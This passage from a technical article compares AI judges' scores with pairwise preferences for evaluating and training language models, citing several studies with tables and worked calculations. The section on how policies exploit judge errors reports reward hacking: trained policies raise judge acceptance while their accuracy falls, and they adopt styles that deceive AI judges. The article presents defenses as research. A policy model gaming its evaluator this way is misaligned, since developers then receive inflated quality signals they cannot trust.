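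If the team did drop tied scores, the equivalent for comparisons would be to drop the verdicts that changed with the order. The bounds used for Llama-3.1-70B can also be calculated for the other judges. For Qwen2-72B on summaries, at least 79.5% of the remaining verdicts agreed with the human judgments, against 75.0% for its scores. The remaining verdicts also did better than scores for the smaller Qwen2 judge and, by less than a percentage point at the lower bound, for both Gemma-2 judges. For the two Mistral judges, the lower bounds were below their score agreement, so it is unclear which kind of label did better. These verdicts cover only part of the data, so the comparison is fair only if the score figures do too.

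Expected scores avoid most ties, but they don't make every judge more accurate. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* compared them with printed scores from 1 to 10, with ties broken at random, on ten sets of pairs with human or GPT-4 labels. Expected scores raised average accuracy from 76% to 80% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 74% to 80% for Phi-4, but lowered it from 74% to 64% for Qwen3-14B. A developer with a few hundred human labels can check before training whether expected scores make their judge more accurate.

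### Information about level in tied scores

He and colleagues also tested whether scores contain fine-grained information. Their datasets have no human scores, so they used scores from GPT-4, Llama-3.1-405B and a separate reward model as references. They measured the Pearson correlation with these references, once for all 2,000 responses in a dataset and once for only the pairs that the judge scored equally. The correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers follow a rising straight line exactly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

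| Judge | With GPT-4, all responses | With GPT-4, tied pairs | With reward model, all responses | With reward model, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-8x7B | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The correlations on tied pairs are about as high as those on all responses, so the reference scores tend to be higher when the judge gives both responses an 8 than when it gives both a 2. A preference label would lose this information, even if the judge could declare a tie.

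The test doesn't show that a judge can distinguish responses of similar quality. Suppose a judge gives both responses to one prompt an 8 and both responses to another prompt a 3. GPT-4 scores the first two 9 and 7 and the other two 4 and 2. The correlation is 0.93, although the judge missed a two-point difference on both prompts. All of the correlation comes from the gap between the prompts. Tied scores indicate only the overall level of the two responses, not which one is better, and the algorithm removes that level in training when it subtracts the group's average.

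All three references are AI models, which also limits the result. GPT-4 and Qwen2-72B may give similar scores partly because both score long or confident answers higher. The correlations with the reward model are lower, at 0.59 to 0.69, and even a high correlation with it wouldn't establish agreement with people.

### Scoring and comparing after the same training

A cleaner test would use the same model and the same training for both formats. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. It used GRPO to train two versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, one to compare two responses and one to score a single response. Both versions reason in writing before they answer.

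Both judges also learned from the same 22,000 artificial pairs, each with one good response and one deliberately worse one. For chat prompts, a model wrote the worse response by answering a distorted version of the prompt. For mathematics problems, the worse response was a solution with the wrong final answer. The comparing judge received a reward for picking the better response. The scoring judge rated the two responses separately, from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. It was never shown correct scores, and received a reward if it scored the better response higher.

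Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the scoring judges do better on a strict measure, which counts a tie in scores or a verdict that changes with the order of the responses as an error. The last two columns below give half credit for both instead. The first two rows use answers to questions with a checkable result, and the others use JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

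| Test and judge | Comparison, right in both orders | Scores, better response higher | Comparison, average of both orders | Scores, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers, 8B | 39.1% | 53.8% | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Checkable answers, 70B | 61.2% | 65.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| JudgeBench, 8B | 42.0% | 57.7% | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| JudgeBench, 70B | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 68.3% |

The small scoring judge's lead of nearly 15 points disappears on the checkable answers. Its scores tied on only 9% of pairs, while the comparing judge changed its verdict on 37%, so counting ties and changed verdicts as errors penalizes the comparing judge far more. On JudgeBench, which has only 350 pairs, the small model did better with scores and the large one with comparisons.

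Extra training against position bias improved the small comparing judge's results on the strict measure but not its accuracy in a single order. When Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded the judge only for being right in both orders, the share of pairs where its verdict changed with the order fell from 37% to 29%, but its single-order accuracy stayed at about 58%.

These pairs have objectively correct answers. The same work also used 10,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote. The table gives agreement with those votes.

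| Judge | Comparison, one verdict | Comparison, 32 samples | Scores, one per response | Scores, average of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.3% | 60.6% | 54.9% | 60.1% |
| 70B | 66.3% | 67.0% | 50.6% | 65.1% |

Ties count as errors, which lowers the accuracy of single scores, and the large judge appears to do no better than chance with one score per response. Averaging 32 scores removes nearly all ties, so the fairer test is between the two columns with 32 samples. There, comparisons are more accurate than averaged scores by 0.5 points for the small judge and 1.9 for the large one. The first difference is within the sampling error, and the second is probably real. The second is also fairly large for this dataset, on which even the much bigger DeepSeek-R1 reached only 68.0%. The averaged scores took 64 calls per pair, twice as many as the comparisons.

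The results are the reverse of those from the ten-judge experiment, but only slightly. The earlier judges were general models without training in either format, and many had a strong position bias. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judges on each pair in both orders, which discourages this bias. Part of the earlier advantage of scores may have come from position bias, which developers can largely remove through training.

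Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a small judge that reads both responses and then scores each one. It agreed with the Chatbot Arena votes on 60.7% of pairs, against 60.3% for the version that names a winner, so asking for scores instead of a choice made almost no difference when the judge saw both responses. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that ratings of two responses shown together differ from ratings given separately. A developer who wants margins can therefore get them from a side-by-side judgment with no visible loss of agreement, though position bias is a risk.

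### Judging research proposals

Both kinds of label can agree poorly with human judgments on harder material. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

That figure comes from comparisons, averaged over both orders. When Fable 5 scored each proposal separately from 1 to 5, to two decimal places, the preferences implied by its scores were right 58% of the time. At the lowest reasoning effort, comparisons were right 48% of the time and scores 46%. With 92 pairs, each percentage has a sampling error of about 5 points, so a two-point difference between formats is too small to be meaningful. Reasoning effort affected this model's accuracy more than the format did, but no other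 model improved with effort in both formats.

The models failed even on pairs that people did not find close. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which one researcher, after discussing the proposals with a colleague, was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. Reversing the order of the proposals still moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, removing that question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

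The human labels in this test also come from scores, and the gaps between scores helped show which judgments were more reliable. Among strongly confident judgments on proposals written for different questions, other researchers' scores favored the same proposal 64% of the time when the first researcher's scores were at least one point apart, and 79% when they were at least two points apart. A plain preference label would have hidden this difference. The 77% estimate for people leaves out ties and uses 85 of the 92 pairs. If the other seven were ties, counting them as half would lower it to 75%.

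Fable 5 scored just above chance, and every other model's result was within the range expected from guessing. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The objection has some support, because the researchers' judgments before discussion matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time.

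## Training on AI scores and training on AI preferences

Labels that agree better with human judgments should train a better policy, and a little evidence supports this. Lee and colleagues trained two policies on AI labels that differed in how well they matched human labels, and the policy trained on the better-matching labels had the higher win rate. But two policies are too few to estimate how much a few points of agreement improve a policy. Agreement tests also use ordinary responses, whereas training moves a policy toward whatever the judge overrates.

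### Asking the judge during training

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, introduced online preference labeling, which replaces DPO's usual fixed dataset with an AI judge's preferences on fresh pairs of responses from the current policy. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the average result decided the winner. The team tried the DPO loss, the IPO loss, which aims for a fixed gap between winner and loser, and the SLiC loss, which stops widening the gap once it passes a fixed size. None of the three takes account of how strongly the judge preferred the winner.

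The policy was a small PaLM 2 model, and the judge was a much larger one. Human raters compared online DPO with DPO trained on a fixed set of human preferences. They preferred online DPO in 64% of comparisons on summaries, 59% on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness. They preferred the fixed-data version in 8%, 20% and 4%, and rated the rest as ties. If each tie counts as half a win, online DPO's win rate on summaries is 78%, close to the 82% from a separate AI evaluator, Gemini Pro.

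Fresh responses alone don't explain this result. When the judge was as small as the policy, Gemini Pro rated online DPO above training on the fixed human dataset in only 36% of comparisons, although human raters scored the two about equally. Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with a reward model choosing the winners. That version won less than 30% of comparisons against the one that took preferences directly from the large judge. Both versions learned from preferences, so removing the reward model made a large difference even though the kind of label stayed the same.

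Lee and colleagues compared a policy trained directly on AI scores from 1 to 10 with one trained through a reward model fitted to AI preferences, using the same small judge for both. People preferred the score-trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, against 68% for the other policy. When they compared the two policies directly, they preferred the score-trained one 60% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the score-trained policy beat the starting model 66% of the time, even though the starting model had also supplied the training scores.

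The 60% figure may not show an advantage of scores themselves, because the score-trained policy also had no reward model to go stale. Lee and colleagues attribute their result to querying the judge directly and avoiding staleness, not to the margins in the scores. Guo and colleagues' experiment makes that explanation plausible.

### From a score to a training weight

He and colleagues built Direct Advantage Regression (DAR) to use scores without a full reinforcement learning algorithm. It begins with an objective that has two drift penalties:

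average advantage − α × KL(new policy ‖ starting model) − β × KL(new policy ‖ current policy)

The first penalty discourages reward hacking, and the second keeps each update small. As with the RLHF objective, the best policy has an exact formula. Write π₀ for the starting model's probability of a response, π_t for the current policy's, and A for the response's advantage. The best policy's probability is proportional to

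π₀^(α/(α+β)) × π_t^(β/(α+β)) × e^(A/(α+β))

The first two factors form a weighted compromise between the two models, and the third favors responses with high scores.

Nobody can sample from this ideal policy directly, but the current policy can write responses and the program can reweight them. Dividing the ideal probability by π_t gives each response's weight, apart from a constant shared by all responses to the prompt:

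weight = (π₀ / π_t)^(α/(α+β)) × e^(A/(α+β))

Training then multiplies the ordinary imitation loss on each response by its weight. The policy learns to copy its own better responses, but copies a response less if that response has already become much more likely than it was at the start.

The policy writes four responses to each prompt, and the judge scores them. The program subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides the results by their standard deviation across the whole batch. This preserves differences in spread between prompts, which GRPO removes by dividing within each group. The program then computes the weights, caps them at 20, and fine-tunes the policy.

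He and colleagues set α + β to 0.05, with α making up a tenth of it. Suppose a response scores 0.1 standard deviations above its group's average, and the current policy makes it 100 times likelier than the starting model did. Its weight is

(1/100)^0.1 × e^(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.63 × 7.39 ≈ 4.7

With a slightly higher advantage, the weight reaches its cap of 20. Leaving drift aside, e^(A/0.05) equals 20 when A is only 0.15. Take the four responses scored 9, 8, 8 and 3, and suppose the batch's standard deviation is two points. Their advantages are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −2. Without the cap, the 9 would get a weight of about 485 million and each 8 a weight of about 22,000. The cap lowers all three weights to 20, and the 3 gets a weight of practically zero, so the policy is trained to imitate the 9 and the 8s equally and the 3 hardly at all.

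DAR therefore discards most of the score margins that motivated it. When a judge gives whole-number scores to four responses, the smallest advantage above zero is a quarter of a point, so every above-average response's weight reaches the cap unless the batch's standard deviation exceeds about 1.7 points. The cap also overrides the drift factor. For a response one standard deviation above average, drift lowers the weight only if the current policy makes the response more than e^170 times as likely as the starting model did.

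The weights still preserve some information from the scores, such as whether responses are tied. When four responses tie, each gets a weight of about 1, so the policy hardly learns from them, whereas a forced choice would train it to prefer one.

The method's results under different settings suggest that the lost margins weren't very important. On helpfulness, lowering α + β to 0.01, which reduces the cap to an advantage of 0.03, worked nearly as well as 0.05. Raising it to 0.1, which preserves more of the margin, did worse. A cap of 20 also did better than a higher or lower one. These changes also affect training stability, so the evidence is only indirect.

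The variation with a single response per prompt favors scores more clearly. With no other response to compare, the method has to weight responses by their scores across prompts, and it still did nearly as well. A judge that only compares responses to the same prompt can't supply those scores. However, Qwen2-72B both supplied the training scores and judged these variations, so the policy may partly have learned to produce responses that Qwen2-72B rates highly.

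### What the training results isolate

In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with labels from Qwen2-72B. GPT-4-Turbo compared each policy's responses with the starting model's on 1,000 test prompts per task. The table gives the win rate of each method's best checkpoint, averaged over three runs, with the average response length in characters in parentheses.

| Method | Labels | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
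|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed dataset | Human preferences | 67.17% (160) | 81.34% (275) | 77.91% (115) |
| Online DPO | AI preferences | 78.47% (207) | 89.77% (654) | 83.55% (45) |
| Online IPO | AI preferences | 76.33% (206) | 79.74% (649) | 84.89% (43) |
| Online SLiC | AI preferences | 78.29% (207) | 90.86% (667) | 83.99% (44) |
| PPO | AI scores | 65.87% (146) | 72.86% (185) | 82.19% (29) |
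| RLOO | AI scores | 80.23% (162) | 88.33% (379) | 84.59% (49) |
| Best-of-four imitation | AI scores | 98.07% (409) | 88.26% (502) | 84.37% (51) |
| DAR | AI scores | 98.27% (250) | 92.67% (362) | 85.84% (51) |

DAR has the highest win rate on every task. But the four methods that learned from scores range from 66% to 98% on summaries, so the type of label can't explain the differences among them. The most informative result is for RLOO, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. It has no cap like DAR's, so it makes fuller use of the margins. RLOO beat online DPO by less than two points on summaries and about one on harmlessness, and lost to it by more than one on helpfulness.

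Best-of-four imitation fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring of four responses and ignores how far ahead that response was. On summaries, it came within 0.2 points of DAR, a difference well below the variation between runs. A judge that only compares pairs of responses could have found a winner among the four in three comparisons, so the jump from about 80% to 98% seems to come from imitating selected responses. Gondara and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment supports this, since the format of the ratings used for selection made little difference.

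The match is less convincing because the best-of-four summaries were much longer, and the AI evaluator may have rewarded length. On helpfulness, DAR beat best-of-four by 4.4 points and online DPO by 2.9, with shorter responses than either. This is the best evidence in the table for DAR as an algorithm, but it doesn't show that DAR did better because it used scores.

When He and colleagues instead trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on scores from a strong reward model, DAR's advantage over RLOO nearly vanished. On MT-Bench, which is graded out of ten, DAR scored 8.53, RLOO 8.50, best-of-four 8.42 and the untrained model 8.40. The DAR and RLOO scores vary by about 0.07 between runs. The comparison did not include a policy trained on preferences.

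He and colleagues also claim that methods using AI scores needed three to five times fewer labels than those using AI preferences, and say this shows that scores are more informative. But the preference methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, half that of DAR, RLOO and best-of-four. Halving the learning rate roughly halves how far a policy moves per step, which might account for a factor of about two in the number of labels needed. The methods also differ in their losses and in how many responses they draw per prompt. The result is therefore only weak evidence that scores are more informative than preferences, though it is good evidence that these particular recipes learned faster.

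The evaluator was an AI judge making pairwise choices, the kind of label He and colleagues consider less reliable. This probably didn't favor their method, because Bansal and colleagues found that evaluation by comparison tended to favor systems trained on comparisons. On harmlessness, though, GPT-4-Turbo used the same contradictory comparison prompt that confused judges in the agreement test. Misread verdicts would shrink the differences between methods, which may be why all seven online methods finished within four points of one another.

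A cleaner experiment would change only the reward, replacing each response's score with its number of wins against the other three, and keep RLOO, the four responses and the learning rate the same.

### Pointwise and pairwise objectives

The form of the loss can matter even when the labels are identical. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight DPO-like methods on the same binary preference pairs. Four were pairwise, meaning their loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' implied rewards. The other four were pointwise, meaning their loss pushes the chosen response's implied reward up and the rejected one's down independently.

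Suppose the implied rewards are 3 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one, with β equal to 1. The pairwise loss is −log sigmoid(2) ≈ 0.13. A simple pointwise loss is

−log sigmoid(3) − log sigmoid(−1) ≈ 0.05 + 1.31 = 1.36

Most of that loss comes from the rejected response, whose reward is above zero even though it is already well below the chosen response's. If both rewards fall by two, to 1 and −1, the pairwise loss stays at 0.13, but the pointwise loss drops to 0.63 even though the order of the responses and the gap between them haven't changed.

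With Llama-3.1-8B, the pairwise methods won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, while the pointwise methods won 13.5% to 17.3%. Every pairwise method also beat every pointwise one with Mistral 7B. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the results were mixed, and a pointwise method came first by a small margin on Reddit summaries. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods use part of a model's capacity to shift all the responses to a prompt up or down together. This would matter most on tasks of medium difficulty, where the model has some spare capacity but not enough for everything.

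This result supports comparing each response with others to the same prompt. Training on scores usually does this too, by subtracting the group's average score. The result doesn't show that AI preferences work better than AI scores, because every method learned from preferences. Gorbatovski and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to online training.

### How a policy exploits a judge's errors

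A rare error in the judge can become the policy's usual behavior. Suppose a judge scores ordinary responses 7, but scores one response in a thousand 10 because of a feature that doesn't improve it. In an agreement test, the error would affect at most about 0.2% of pairs. But under RLHF's penalized objective with β = 0.3, the three-point lead multiplies the odds of writing such a response by e^(3/0.3), or about 22,000. The policy that maximizes this objective would write such a response 96% of the time, compared with 2% if β were 1.

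Training on comparisons does not protect against a judge that overrates one kind of response. If the judge prefers that kind 95% of the time, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it log(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9 higher, and the policy learns almost the same thing as it would from the judge's scores. A trained reward model also adds its own errors as it becomes outdated, which Pan and colleagues describe as a change from interpolation to extrapolation.

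Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect with a score-based reward. Wang used GRPO, without a drift penalty, to train a policy with half a billion parameters on school mathematics problems. A judge that couldn't see the correct answer judged whether each solution was correct, and its calibrated probability of answering yes was the reward. The table shows how often each judge scored a correct solution above a wrong one before training, and how acceptance and true accuracy on 200 new problems changed over 150 steps.

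| Judge | Correct scored above wrong | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 83% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76% | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |

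Every judge accepted more answers after training, but none of the policies had become more accurate by step 150. In one case with a larger policy, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Better judges were harder to fool, but size alone was a poor guide, since the Qwen and OLMo judges differed despite being about the same size.

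Wang also trained policies with a reward for answers that were actually correct. This raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 points, while training on the judges' scores produced no clear gain. With the correctness reward, the half-billion-parameter policy's accuracy held steady but didn't clearly improve. The weaker judges' scores were therefore responsible for that policy's collapse, but judging errors don't explain why it failed to improve.

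A high agreement rate doesn't always predict how well a judge will work in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained small judges, some of which reasoned before scoring, to reproduce the 0–9 scores of a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. After this training, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed much less in how well they agreed with the large judge, but they had very different effects on policies. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges earned ever higher rewards, while the large judge's scores for the policies' responses began to fall. Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned high rewards in training and high scores from the large judge.

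Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the policies' apparent success came from a style of output that deceived AI judges, including ones not used in training. One such policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A separate AI evaluator can therefore miss the problem if it shares the training judge's weaknesses.

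Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with judges that compared two responses, which required much more computation. Again, reasoning judges did better, and an 8-billion-parameter policy outranked several frontier models on the benchmark. That ranking is hard to explain by better answers alone.

Other signs of over-optimization appear with both kinds of label. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the preference-trained policies wrote the longest helpful replies, at about 650 to 670 characters, against 185 to 502 for the score-trained ones. This fits Tripathi and colleagues' finding that comparisons can amplify surface features, though the preference losses may also encourage length. On summaries, best-of-four imitation, which used scores, produced the longest responses. Guo and colleagues saw DPO's win rate drop sharply after about 3,500 steps of training on a fixed dataset of old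 human labels, while online DPO kept improving.

A policy can also learn from a judge's unjustifiably low confidence in some kinds of answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, a paper from November 2026, describes policies that consistently refuse to give correct answers they can produce, because the judge was slightly underconfident about answers of that kind.

None of these experiments measures whether scores or comparisons are easier to exploit when everything else is equal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly notes that tasks, evaluators and measures differ too much across the wider literature to support a single law of over-optimization.

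### Defenses against over-optimization

The drift penalty is the oldest defense, and the example with β shows how much its strength can matter. But the penalty also holds back real improvement, and Liu and colleagues left it out because it didn't improve their results. Developers can instead stop training when an independent measure of quality levels off or falls. Guo and colleagues used Gemini Pro for evaluation partly to have such an independent measure, but the deceptive policies show why some checks should come from people or from tests with known answers.

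Changing how the judge works can help more than adding instructions. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that judges without a reference answer reward plausibility, and that stronger judges, groups of judges, and prompts to recompute the answer didn't remove the error. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, down from 71.9%. This method suits problems with one correct answer that the judge can find. It helps less with essays or research plans, where many good responses are possible.

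*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* reports that a jury of several judges keeps the doubts its members share, so the policy still inherits them. Developers can also screen a judge before training, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which of a judge's known weaknesses a policy will exploit.

Updating the reward during training addresses weaknesses that appear only as the policy changes. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned at length about research plans written by Claude Haiku 4.5, then wrote a critique of each plan and scored it. Training directly on those scores was the upper benchmark, but it was too expensive for practical use. The cheaper methods used Haiku itself as the regular judge and corrected it during training with Opus's critiques of new responses.

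## Building rewards from comparisons

GRPO requires a numerical reward for every response, but a comparison only shows which response the judge prefers. Developers who believe that judges are better at comparing responses than scoring them have therefore looked for ways to turn many comparisons into a reward, usually by counting how many other responses each one beats.

One reason to build rewards from comparisons is that scores bunch together as training goes on. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a policy whose responses to a prompt become more and more alike, until the judge scores nearly all of them between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. When they graded one group of responses repeatedly, each response's score varied between gradings about as much as scores varied between responses. GRPO's rescaling then turns this noise into advantages as large as those from real differences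 in quality. The example covers only one prompt, but it is consistent with the frequent ties other researchers found among scores. Comparisons can also detect differences that scores miss, as Landesberg found on pairs with tied scores.

A judge that compares isn't always more accurate, though. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a judge trained to compare pieces of creative writing picked the better one 57.5% of the time, against 64.7% for the team's reward model, which scores each piece separately. The comparing judge was trained on much less data, so the result doesn't show which format is better.

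### Why the probability of a verdict makes a poor reward

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained two judges from the same small Llama model on the same human preferences. One was an ordinary reward model, and the other was a generative reward model, which writes an analysis of two responses and then names the better one. The generative model was clearly better at identifying the preferred response on benchmarks, but policies trained with it were only slightly better than those trained with the ordinary model. Wang and colleagues blame this small gain on the usual way of turning the generative model's verdicts into rewards.

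In that method, the policy first writes a reference response with greedy decoding. The judge compares each sampled response with the reference, and the reward is the probability of the token for the sampled response winning. A judge that answers without reasoning first might give 0.55 to a narrow winner and 0.9 to a clear one. As with scores, a judge that reasons first has usually reached its verdict before it produces that token, so the probability is close to 0 or 1.

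Wang and colleagues measured this collapse by recording the probabilities that a reasoning judge gave to its final labels. They found that 42.3% of the probabilities were below 0.1, 46.0% were above 0.9, and only 11.7% lay between. The judge labeled responses one at a time, so these figures are indirect evidence about judges that compare responses, but a finished argument should have the same effect on both kinds of judge.

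If five of eight responses beat the reference, their rewards are all close to 1 and the other three are close to 0, so the advantages are about 0.77 and −1.29. The best response therefore gets about the same advantage as the fifth best. If all eight beat the reference, GRPO magnifies any tiny differences that remain between their rewards. Turning off the judge's reasoning restores intermediate probabilities but loses any benefit from the reasoning.

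### Two ways to count wins

Wang and colleagues want a reward that preserves order, so that a preferred response always gets a higher reward, and reflects margins, so that the gap in reward is proportional to the gap in quality. GRPO's advantages don't depend on the level or scale of the rewards, so a reward with proportional gaps gives the policy the same update as the true quality would.

In the first method, the judge compares every pair of sampled responses. A response's reward is 0.1 times its number of wins, so with eight responses the rewards can range from 0 to 0.7. The second method counts each sampled response's wins against a fixed set of anchors, which are responses to the same prompt that a reference model writes before training.

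Wang and colleagues keep the anchors fixed because anchors from the current policy would improve along with it, so an unchanged response would win less often. This drop matters less under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward. Counting wins within the group, where the opponents also keep improving, worked nearly as well. Fixed anchors do let a developer track progress, because the policy's average number of wins against them can rise. The average within a group never changes, since every win is another response's loss.

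Fixed anchors also need to be about as good as the policy's responses. Once all the responses beat all eight anchors, every reward is 0.8 and the policy learns nothing. Anchors that are too strong cause the same problem. *QUEST* (2026) trained a policy to write research reports and compared its early reports with those of a stronger model, but the judge answered "lose" nearly every time. Scores had not worked either, because about half were close to the maximum.

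### Whether a win count measures margin or rank

Within a group, win counts reflect the margin between two responses only if other responses fall between them. This limits Wang and colleagues' argument that win counts reflect margins because a much better response beats more opponents. When a judge's verdicts are consistent, the best of eight responses has seven wins, the next has six, and so on down to zero. GRPO turns these counts into advantages from 1.53 to −1.53 in equal steps, whether the responses are nearly identical or very different. The count is then a rank and loses the margins, as the wins did for the responses scored 9, 8, 8 and 3.

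Anchors can do better if they vary in quality. If eight anchors are spread across the scale so that those four responses beat 8, 7, 7 and 1 of them, the advantages are 0.81, 0.45, 0.45 and −1.71, almost the same as those from the scores. If all eight anchors would score 5, the wins are 8, 8, 8 and 0, and the best response loses its lead over the next two. Anchors written by one model for one prompt are probably closer to the second case. Wang and colleagues found that more anchors helped at first, but results leveled off or fell slightly with very large numbers such as 256, perhaps because the anchors became repetitive.

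Neither count always preserves the order of preference. If the comparisons form a cycle, a response can have as many wins as one it lost to, and two responses that beat the same anchors tie even if one is better.

### Majority votes and the Kemeny rule

A judge that reasons before giving a verdict may judge the same pair differently from one run to the next. Wang and colleagues therefore ask for eight verdicts and take the majority. If each verdict is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right 87% of the time, counting a four-to-four split as half. Voting doesn't correct position bias if the responses appear in the same order all eight times.

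The votes also help to repair cycles. Suppose that A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. Each response has one win, so all three get the same reward. Applied to votes, the Kemeny rule picks the order A, B, C. This overrules one vote for B over A, two for C over B and five for C over A, the fewest of any order:

1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes

The next best ranking, C, A, B, overrules 10, and the other four overrule between 12 and 16.

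Eight responses can be ranked in 40,320 ways, so Wang and colleagues use a shortcut instead of checking every ranking. They accept verdicts in order of winning margin, starting with the largest, and discard any that would complete a cycle. In the example, they accept A over B and then B over C. Those two verdicts place A above C, so they discard the verdict for C over A. The shortcut doesn't always find the best ranking in larger groups.

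After the repair, a response's reward is 0.1 times the number of responses ranked below it. A, B and C get rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which become advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. This gives the policy a training signal, but the largest gap is between A and C, the one pair where the judge preferred the lower-ranked response. The repair also discards the size of each majority, so an 8–0 verdict counts the same as a 5–3 verdict. Using the share of votes as a soft label would keep that information.

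### Results with ranking-based rewards

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained judges on about 40,000 human comparisons from HelpSteer3, including the annotators' written reasons. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt and eight anchors where needed. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter judge and a policy that reasons before answering. WildBench uses requests from real users.

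| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Verdict probability, with reasoning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Verdict probability, without reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Same, with eight votes and cycle repair | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
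| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Same, with eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

The headline gains are from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2, each measured from the version of the probability method that did better on that benchmark. Most of the improvement came from counting wins. Voting added 1.9 of the 5.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.2 of the 3.2 points on Arena-Hard v2, or about one of its 500 prompts. When the policy answered without reasoning, voting lowered the anchor method's AlpacaEval result from 35.2% to 34.8%.

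The first two benchmarks use comparisons, and Bansal and colleagues found that evaluation by comparison can favor systems trained on comparisons. But counting wins improved results on WildBench, which scores each response separately, and on MATH-500, which has checkable answers.

The value of cycle repair is less clear. Removing it lowered the AlpacaEval result by 1.9 points with the larger judge and 0.6 with the smaller one. The 1.9-point drop is larger than the 1.3 points that votes and repair together added in the table, which suggests that differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

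Extra computation doesn't explain the main result. With a 3-billion-parameter judge and the same number of calls for each method, counting wins within the group gave 36.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.8% for taking majority verdicts against the reference response and 30.1% for averaging the verdict probabilities. However, the probability method compares each response with only one reference, while the ranking methods use seven or eight opponents. Averaging probabilities over all eight anchor responses would show whether the gain comes from counting wins or from having more opponents.

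The baselines also leave out a strong judge that scores responses one at a time. The ordinary reward model was trained on the same choices but not on the written reasons, and no policy was trained on ratings from 1 to 10, expected scores or a rubric. The experiment is good evidence that, with a judge that compares responses, win counts work better than verdict probabilities, but it doesn't show that comparing responses works better than scoring them individually.

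### The cost in judge calls

Scoring m responses takes m calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes m(m − 1)/2 calls, and comparing each response with n anchors takes m × n. For 16 responses, scoring takes 16 calls, comparing every pair takes 120, and comparing each response with eight anchors takes 128. Judging every pair in both orders takes 240 calls, and taking eight votes per pair in one order takes 960.

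Anchors save calls only if

m × n < m(m − 1)/2, or n < (m − 1)/2

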